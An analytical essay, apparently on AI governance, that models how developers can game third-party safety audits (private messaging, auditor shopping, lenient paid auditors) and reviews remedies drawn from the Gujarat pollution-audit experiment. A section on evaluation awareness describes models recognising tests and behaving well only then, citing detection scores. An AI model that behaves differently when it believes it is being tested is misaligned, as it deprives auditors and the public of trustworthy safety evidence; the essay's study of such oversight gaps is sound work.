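Auditors who can't observe how a developer produces its messages may still be able to count them. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender can't gain by tampering with its messages while keeping their frequencies the same. For example, a university that promised a certain proportion of A grades can't give everyone an A without someone noticing.

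With one auditor, a developer that wants approval regardless of safety passes this test. Its best policy produces 200 passes for every 300 models. It could swap a safe model's pass for an unsafe model's fail, but it has no reason to because the number of approvals would stay the same. In this case, a public pass rate can completely replace commitment.

The answer changes if the developer cares which models pass. In Lin and Liu's example, a school would rather place its good students than its weak ones, so its best policy is credible. They contrast this with a used-car dealer who would rather keep the good cars. The dealer would secretly pass bad cars in place of good ones, so buyers ignore the grades and buy nothing. A developer that fears lawsuits over unsafe releases resembles the school. It would resemble the dealer if it kept using rejected models internally and safe models were more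 valuable to it there than unsafe ones.

When auditors get separate messages, each can check only its own record, which may not reveal that the developer has abandoned its policy. Under the private policy, each auditor receives favourable messages on 200 of 300 models. Suppose the developer instead sends favourable messages to two randomly chosen auditors for every model, safe or not. Each auditor still receives about 200, so none of the three records looks unusual, but the panel clears every model.

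The auditors would find out quickly if they compared notes.

| Favourable messages per model | Promised policy, out of 300 | After the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 100 | 0 |
| Two | 150 | 300 |
| None | 50 | 0 |

Under the promised policy, half of all models get exactly two favourable messages, so the chance of this happening ten times in a row is about one in 1,000. The panel's published decisions would be weaker evidence of a broken promise, because ten clearances in a row would happen 16 percent of the time even if the developer kept its promise. A company that releases three models a year would need more than three years to complete ten audits, and its tests would probably change in the meantime.

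Auditors who keep separate records and understand this loophole won't trust the private policy. They can trust a policy only if it leaves the developer no spare favourable messages to use on other models. If the policy treats the three auditors alike, each cleared model must then get exactly two favourable messages. The 100 safe models receive at most 200 of these messages, and unsafe models can't receive more than that. The total is therefore at most 400, so the panel clears at most 200 models. This brings the developer's value back to 2/3, and treating the auditors differently doesn't raise it.

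If the auditors pool their records after each verdict, they close the loophole but also make the original private policy believable again. The developer can't change the combined pattern without being detected and has no reason to swap models within it, so it gets its 5/6. Pooling records only after the verdict helps the developer keep a promise that makes the panel less accurate. To remove the private policy's advantage, the auditors have to compare messages before they vote.

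## What changes when auditors test the model themselves?

Running a weak test themselves does not help the auditors, because the developer compensates by making its evidence less informative. Suppose the three auditors pool all their evidence, including the result of one test they run themselves. The test always passes a safe model, and it catches an unsafe one with probability *d*, the catch rate. The developer knows *d* when it sets its disclosure policy.

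As before, the developer sends a favourable message about every safe model and a share *b* of unsafe ones. After a favourable message and a clean test, the auditors' belief that the model is safe is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{favourable, clean}) = \frac{1}{1+2b(1-d)}$$

This is at least 1/2 when *b*(1 − *d*) is at most 1/2. If the test catches 30 percent of unsafe models, *b* can therefore rise from 50 to 71 percent. The table shows the developer's best policy for 300 models, 100 of them safe.

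| Catch rate (*d*) | Unsafe models with a favourable message | Unsafe models the panel clears | Probability of clearance | How often the panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 143 | 100 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 80 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 40 | 0.47 | 87% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0.33 | 100% |

At a catch rate of 1/2, the developer sends a favourable message about every model, so its evidence contains no information. The developer can't compensate for higher catch rates, and from 1/2 upward its value is 1/3 + (2/3)(1 − *d*).

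The turning point is a catch rate of 1/2 because a weaker test cannot change a verdict by itself. Auditors who had only a test with a catch rate of 0.3 would be 42 percent confident in a model that passed, so they would reject every model.

The turning point is higher for stricter auditors. At an approval threshold of 0.9, a test reduces the developer's value only if it catches more than 94 percent of unsafe models. With or without the test, these auditors approve at most 11 unsafe models among the 300. If the test catches 80 percent, the developer can send favourable messages about 56 unsafe models instead of 11, and 11 are still approved.

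A test with false alarms hurts the developer without helping the auditors. Suppose a test with a catch rate of 0.3 also fails one safe model in ten. The panel then clears 90 safe models and 90 unsafe ones, so the developer's value falls to 0.6. But the panel also rejects ten safe models and is still right only two times in three.

Auditors do better if the developer doesn't expect the test. If the developer keeps to its usual policy and the auditors run a test with a catch rate of 0.3, they catch 30 of the 100 unsafe models that would otherwise have passed. The clearance rate falls to 57 percent, and the panel is right 77 percent of the time.

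### Three tests with the same blind spot

Suppose each of three auditors has a test that catches 30 percent of unsafe models. If the tests miss unsafe models independently, all three miss a given unsafe model 34.3 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Together they catch 65.7 percent, and clearance falls to about 0.56. If all three tests catch the same 30 percent, clearance stays at 2/3.

In that comparison, the auditors pool everything. The next table shows the developer's value when they share less. The quota is two, and the developer sends each auditor a separate message where that helps the developer.

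| Auditors' tests | They share nothing | They share test results only | They share everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three with the same blind spot | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Three with independent misses | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Sharing test results helps only to the extent that the tests differ. Sharing the developer's messages removes the developer's gain from messaging auditors privately, even when the tests are identical. Independent tests remove most of that gain even if the auditors share nothing. The developer can no longer rely on sending favourable messages to only two of the three auditors to clear an unsafe model, because one of those two may catch the problem. It therefore does best to send all three the same message, in case one of them does.

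Real tests probably fall between these extremes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) takes its model of shared failure from reliability engineering, where it describes backup components that fail together. Some faults escape every auditor for a common reason, and the auditors miss other faults independently. If each test catches 30 percent of unsafe models and the auditors pool everything, the shared-failure model gives these results.

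| Unsafe models in the common blind spot | Caught by three tests together | Developer's value with three tests | Developer's value with unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 47% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the common blind spot covers half of all unsafe models, no number of such tests brings the developer below 2/3. Two tests with unrelated misses would do better, since together they catch 51 percent of unsafe models. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly conclude that in audits of AI agents, one auditor built on different technology can be worth more than any number of auditors that share the audited system's weaknesses.

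Nobody appears to have measured how often AI safety evaluators miss the same problems. The closest figures are for AI models that grade other models' work, which is relevant because auditors increasingly use AI agents. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

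The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. Nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. Using models from different companies helps only somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

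If the misses of the three safety tests had a correlation of 0.39, the tests would together catch only 48 percent of unsafe models, and the developer would keep its 2/3. Classifying sentences is very different from testing for dangerous behaviour, and the misses of expert teams with different methods may overlap less. But separate teams can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

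### A test the auditor never has to run

A conclusive test can restrain the developer even if it is expensive. Suppose a test reveals whether a model is safe but costs the auditors a tenth of what a correct verdict is worth to them. After a favourable message, they will run it if they think the model is more than 10 percent likely to be unsafe. They would then reject every unsafe model, so the developer does better to make its own evidence convincing enough that they don't run the test. Its favourable message leaves them 90 percent confident that the model is safe, as if their approval threshold were 0.9, and the developer's value drops from 67 to 37 percent. The panel is right 96 percent of the time, although nobody runs the test.

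Matysková and Montes (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*. If the receiver can acquire any kind of information, and its cost follows a standard form, the sender loses nothing by supplying whatever the receiver would have acquired, so there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver acquires nothing. Lowering the receiver's cost of information never helps the sender. With two states and two actions, it also never hurts the receiver, provided the sender gains from persuasion.

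Both qualifications matter for audits. When the receiver has only a test of fixed precision, the sender may prefer to let it run the test. When the receiver has more than two options, being able to get information more easily can leave it worse off. In Matysková and Montes's example, the receiver reacts to evidence more strongly than the sender would like, so the sender holds evidence back to prevent extreme decisions. The easier it is for the receiver to do its own research, the more evidence the sender may have to hold back to stop it from looking further. A regulator that can restrict a model, ban it or approve it with conditions might face the same problem.

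The developer may also be unsure of an auditor's standards. It could offer a menu of evidence packages, hoping that strict and lenient auditors would choose different ones. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the receiver has two options and payoffs are linear, such a menu is no better for the sender than offering everyone the same package. The receiver in that paper has private information about its own preferences, not about the facts.

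*Experimental design to persuade* (Kolotilin, 2015) finds that the sender's payoff falls as public information about the facts becomes more precise. In the example with a free test, the payoff falls only when the catch rate is above 1/2.

Sharing results can weaken the threat of a costly test, because each auditor may wait for another to run it. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) studies receivers who decide simultaneously whether to check the facts, each with a private cost of checking. Suppose the developer's evidence leaves two auditors 40 percent confident, their thresholds are about 1/2, and a conclusive check costs each of them between zero and half the value of a correct verdict. The paper's formulas then give the following results.

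| | Findings stay private | Findings always reach both auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an auditor checks | 80% | 44% |
| Chance that it ends up knowing the truth | 80% | 69% |
| Chance that its verdict is wrong | 8% | 12% |
| Average spending on checks, as a share of a correct verdict's value | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The auditors are better off when they share results, because they save more on checks than they lose through mistakes. The public might disagree, since it is harmed by the mistakes and gets none of the savings. A panel could avoid the problem by assigning each check to a named auditor and paying for it.

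Lukyanov and Safaryan also find cases in which cheaper checks leave every receiver worse informed. Their sender has to pay to produce evidence. When checks become cheaper, the sender may stop producing evidence, and the receivers' additional checks don't make up for the loss.

### Access and pooled queries

Once the auditors' tests catch more than half of unsafe models, the developer's remaining way to influence the findings is to limit the auditors' access. If the developer could reduce the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.5, its value would rise from 0.47 to 0.67. The limits on time, staff and records in current agreements could all lower the catch rate, even where the developer imposes them for security or cost reasons.

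A developer may lose nothing by giving auditors a small amount of access. Suppose each day of testing catches a tenth of the unsafe models that earlier days missed. After six days the auditors have caught 47 percent of them, and the developer's value is still 2/3. After 14 days they have caught 77 percent, and its value falls to 0.49. A developer can therefore appear open by granting a short visit, without giving up any clearances.

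Auditors can learn more from a limited number of queries by sharing the answers. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studies auditors who each have a fixed number of queries to check whether a model treats two groups equally, such as men and women, or married and unmarried people. If they share the answers afterwards, a query about a married woman helps both the auditor who studies gender and the one who studies marital status.

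Simulations of this used three datasets, with the recorded outcomes as the model's answers. When two auditors collaborated, the average error fell by 17 to 25 percent. Sharing answers afterwards helped in every case, and helped more as more auditors joined.

Coordinating the queries in advance sometimes gave worse results. The auditors divided the population into every combination of their characteristics and sent the same number of queries to each. If each auditor studies one yes-or-no characteristic, two auditors have four subgroups to cover and five have 32. If five auditors have 500 queries each, every subgroup gets about 78. A subgroup containing 40 percent of the population would get only 3 percent of the queries, although it has the most influence on the result. In the simulations, the error fell as the number of auditors rose from two to four, then barely improved or got worse at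 five. de Vos and colleagues prove that under realistic conditions the error eventually grows without limit as more auditors join.

The equal split causes the problem, not coordination itself. An ideal allocation would also improve as auditors joined, but it requires knowledge of the model that they don't have. A large group can come close to it by querying the model at random and sharing the answers afterwards.

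These gains come from reducing random error, and they depend on the model answering auditors as it answers everyone else.

### Developers who know what the auditors will test

So far the catch rate has been a fixed property of the test, but a developer that knows which harms the auditors will look for can lower it by fixing those harms and neglecting others. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor that has limited capacity for follow-up and sees statistics with noise added to protect privacy. The developer sees how the auditor divides its attention, then decides how much effort to spend on reducing each harm.

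In the paper's example, three harms start out equally severe, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. When the auditor watches all three equally, the developer puts the same effort into reducing each. If the auditor then concentrates on the first, the developer doubles its effort there and cuts its effort on the other two by 72 percent. Total harm still falls by about 5 percent because the first harm counts for more. An auditor that can't watch everything can therefore steer the developer's effort toward the harms that matter most, provided it knows which those are. But if three auditors all watch the same harm, the developer has little reason to work on the rest.

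A provider can also behave differently when it is being audited. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, and removed the advertisements those searches would find. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a fairness audit with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by altering two answers.

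An auditor can catch altered answers by including some queries for which it already knows the model's true answers. If 20 of the 400 queries are of this kind and the provider can't tell which, the auditor has about a 10 percent chance of noticing the manipulation if two answers are altered, and a 64 percent chance if 20 are. To make the provider alter more answers, Godinot and colleagues propose having it answer a much larger set of queries. The auditor then uses cryptography to retrieve a subset without revealing which queries it chose, so a provider that wants to hide unfairness has to falsify answers across the whole set.

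### Models that recognise tests

Even if auditors hide the purpose of a query from the developer, the model itself may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability, called *evaluation awareness*, undermines an audit if it leads the model to behave differently during tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a test.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a coding assistant that has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, in which case it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did this one time in 100, whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the probability of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. If it recognised every test and behaved well each time, the same results would leave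 the probability at 50 percent. If it recognised only 90 percent of the tests, the probability would still be 27 percent.

An unsafe model that behaves well whenever it recognises a behavioural test will pass that test, whoever runs it. In the running example, if more than half of unsafe models passed every behavioural test for this reason, no amount of pooling would bring the developer below 2/3. The developer's own tests would miss these models too, so even full disclosure wouldn't expose them.

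Current models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, and these companies have since released newer models.

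The scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They don't measure how often a model thinks about this unprompted, or whether it then changes its behaviour, so nobody can use them to work out the size of the blind spot. Li and colleagues note that a model might instead behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. A safe model could then fail, producing a false alarm like those described earlier.

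Developers usually report a different measure, the share of responses in which a model states that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) found that Beam mentioned testing about as often in evaluations as it normally did in deployment, except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that these rates may be unreliable, and cites evidence that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

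High rates of evaluation awareness can stop an audit altogether. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case, documented by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Declining was more honest than reporting a clean result, but it left anyone relying on the evaluator without an assessment.

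More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In tests that simulated ordinary use, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real use, while traditional evaluations produced substantially higher rates. But an outside auditor would probably need examples of real use to build such a simulation, and the developer holds most of them.

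Auditors can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers have changed how models behave on safety tests by altering this kind of activity directly. An auditor who uses these methods may catch models that pass every behavioural test, and so could add more to a panel than another auditor who only sends prompts. The auditor would need access to the model's internals, which again depends on the developer.

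## What if the developer chooses and pays the auditors?

A developer that picks its own auditors can gain far more than one that sends private messages to a fixed panel. Suppose it can commission as many auditors as it likes and needs only one favourable report. The formula for the private value then applies with a quota of one. The table shows the result for 1,000 models, of which 100 are safe (a prior of 0.1).

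| Auditors commissioned | Safe models cleared | Unsafe models cleared | Developer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 1 |

The public value is 0.2 in every row, and the developer gains by misleading each auditor about different models. With five auditors, half of the models each auditor approves are safe, but only one in six of the models approved by at least one auditor is safe.

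### Readers who can't count the auditors

A reader who knows that the developer commissioned five auditors can correct for this. After seeing one favourable report, that reader is only 17 percent confident, and so rejects the model or asks for the other four reports. A reader who assumes that the one report is the only one is 50 percent confident and accepts all 600 models.

Readers who know that some developers shop for favourable audits, but not which ones, can't correct for it case by case. Suppose half of all developers commission one auditor and half commission five. A model with a single favourable report then has a 25 percent chance of being safe, so readers reject every developer. This also hurts developers that hired only one auditor, because they can't easily prove that they didn't hire four more.

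Shopping for a favorable audit helps a developer even when it controls none of the evidence. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, the issuer of a security sees several ratings and publishes the best one. Each agency's estimate is unbiased, but the published ratings are biased upward, and investors don't correct for the selection. Agencies mostly agree about simple securities, so the issuer gains little by shopping. They disagree more about complex ones, and more competition among agencies makes the bias worse because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

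The same thing would happen with honest AI auditors. Suppose each runs an independent test that passes 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and the prior is 1/3. If the model passes any of the tests, the developer publishes one of the passes.

| Auditors tried | Unsafe models with a pass to publish | Chance that a model with a published pass is safe | Belief of a reader who assumes one auditor |
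|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 36% | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 43% | 67% |
| 10 | 89% | 36% | 67% |

If the developer had to publish all five results, a reader who went by the majority would accept 94 percent of safe models and 6 percent of unsafe ones. Tests that miss different things make a panel more accurate when it pools its results, but they also give a developer who is looking for a favorable result more chances to get one. A larger pool of evaluators therefore helps only if developers have to disclose every audit they commission.

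### Lenient auditors

A developer can also choose auditors with lower standards. With a prior of 1/3, replacing a single auditor whose threshold is 0.5 with one whose threshold is 0.4 raises the developer's value from 67 to 83 percent, the same gain as from sending private messages to a panel of three.

Payment can lower an auditor's threshold without anyone lying. Suppose an auditor values approving a safe model and rejecting an unsafe one equally, but expects to lose future work whenever it rejects. Let *f* be the value of that work as a share of the value of a correct verdict. The auditor approves if its belief is at least

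$$\frac{1-f}{2}$$

If *f* is 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If *f* is 1/3, the threshold falls to the prior, and the auditor approves every model even without evidence. Auditors who care most about avoiding wrongful approvals are harder to sway. If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection, losing work that matters a fifth as much as a wrongful rejection lowers the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.88.

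Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor who is paid the same fee whatever they find may still think that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can have the same worry about access. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may also have conflicts of interest because they own shares in the company they assess or hope to work there later.

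### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

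The existing rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strip auditors of their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

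A random half of the plants moved to a new system with four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

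Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants. The approximate results are below.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, many false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne dust, auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

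Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

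The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because plants got them as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, so that part probably had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could simply pocket the higher fee if nobody repeated their readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

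### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors could measure the pollution themselves, but their incentives were enough to make their reports unreliable, so the plants had little need to design clever evidence. An AI auditor with excellent access could fail in the same way, and sharing evidence would not help if every auditor on the panel wanted to please the same client.

AI evaluators may be less compromised than Gujarat's auditors were. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain plenty of criticism, even though Anthropic chose METR and could veto the earlier reviews. Evaluators that depend on their reputation with the public and other researchers also have more to lose from a flattering report than a firm selling cheap audits to textile plants does.

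The remedy is harder to copy in AI auditing because an engineer can check a pollution reading by taking another one, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a model is safe. A second team could rerun an AI auditor's tests and confirm the scores, but this wouldn't show whether the tests were the right ones or whether the auditor interpreted the results fairly.

Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In AI, only one or two teams may be qualified to examine a particular risk, and they need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where starting with a new client takes a lot of work. They note that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, but that even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reports have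 not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight.

The fall in emissions depended on a regulator that punished bad results. A critical report on an AI model does not automatically lead to a comparable penalty, so making reports more honest might change developers' behaviour less than it changed polluters' behaviour.

### Proposals for AI

Who appoints the auditors will matter more if audits become compulsory. California and dozens of countries want this, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in fields from finance to healthcare and concluded that AI auditors need to be selected and paid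 independently. Proposals for achieving this fall into four groups.

Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues argue that standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum already says in its AEF-1 standard that payment should not depend on results. To stop the shopping shown in the tables above, the terms would also have to require developers to announce each audit before it starts, including any they later abandon. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker of each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions, which could also list these announcements.

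Brundage and colleagues want public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the companies they audit. They would still let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15 percent, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. Disclosing financial ties helps readers only if they can judge how much those ties affected the verdict.

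Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. A single developer could then no longer punish an assessor by hiring another. Developers as a group would still have influence if they could reduce their contributions, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors pay for ratings removes the bias but may leave too few people willing to pay, a problem that a levy would also avoid.

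A regulator or professional body could assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This wouldn't end arguments about independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, and a government that appointed auditors could favour those who shared its politics.

Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the problem firsthand but would also benefit from more funding for audits. OpenAI still chose its own assessors in the agreements announced that November.

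### Why developers want to choose

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the views of leading AI companies through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It doesn't argue directly against having outsiders appoint auditors, but it gives three reasons for developers to control which auditors get access and when.

The first reason is security, because assessors may handle models without their usual safeguards, or details that would help someone get round those safeguards. The forum says that assessors should prove they can protect such material before they receive it, and get only the minimum they need. The second is that expertise is scarce. Few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, and outside assessors' methods vary in quality. The third is timing. Developers know when a model version is ready for useful testing,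 and an appointment process could delay a release by weeks.

These are good reasons to let developers exclude an evaluator that is insecure or unqualified, but not to let them choose freely among those that meet the standard. A professional body could approve a list of evaluators in advance, check each one's security and have contracts ready, so that an appointment took only days. The developer could object to an evaluator but would have to give reasons.

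The developer's right to object to evaluators would need limits, though. Suppose five evaluators are qualified, four with a threshold of 0.9 and one with a threshold of 0.5, and the prior is 1/3. A developer that chooses freely picks the lenient evaluator and gets 67 percent of its models approved, compared with 37 percent under a strict one. If a third party picks at random and the developer learns the choice before designing its evidence, the average approval rate falls to 43 percent. That average rises to 47 percent if the developer can remove two strict evaluators from the list, and to 52 percent if it can remove three.

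The forum also says that confidence in a model's safety grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. That is true only if readers hear from all the parties, including those that reached a different conclusion.

### Would seeing each other's results discipline a lenient auditor?

When auditors depend on the developer for work, sharing evidence still limits the developer, but it can't undo the effect of that dependence. The next table gives the developer's value for three auditors, a quota of two and a prior of 1/3. Dependent auditors have a threshold that has fallen to 0.4.

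| | Independent auditors | Dependent auditors |
|---|---|---|
| They share nothing | 0.83 | 1 |
| They share everything | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Sharing could also change the auditors' standards, in either direction. A lenient auditor risks embarrassment if a colleague saw the same evidence and published a warning. Suppose an auditor that rejects a model loses future work worth 0.2 of a correct verdict. To bring its threshold back from 0.4 to 0.5, it would have to expect a loss of reputation worth 0.4 whenever it approved an unsafe model. This is twice the value of the lost work because a model at the 0.5 threshold has only a half chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models come to light only half the time, the loss when one does would have to be 0.8. A colleague willing to publish a contrary finding makes exposure more likely, so a smaller loss would be enough.

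If the developer chose all the auditors, knowing each other's verdicts instead puts pressure on them to approve. An auditor that learns the other two will approve knows it would be the only one to reject. The developer can easily replace one critic and call it an outlier, but would struggle to explain replacing a whole panel. These auditors should share their evidence freely but submit their verdicts at the same time, so that none of them knows in advance whether it would be the only one to reject.

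The Gujarat experiment offers a little evidence that checks can discipline auditors. Late in the experiment, audit firms whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative. The engineers had no stake in the plants' business, so the result is weaker evidence of what auditors would do if only other auditors checked their work.

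Adding one independently appointed auditor who reads everything may not be enough, because the developer may not need that auditor's approval. Suppose the independent auditor has a threshold of 0.5 and joins two dependent ones with thresholds of 0.4. With a quota of two, the developer can ignore the independent auditor, persuade the other two and still get 83 percent of its models cleared. If clearance requires the independent auditor's approval, the figure falls to 67 percent.
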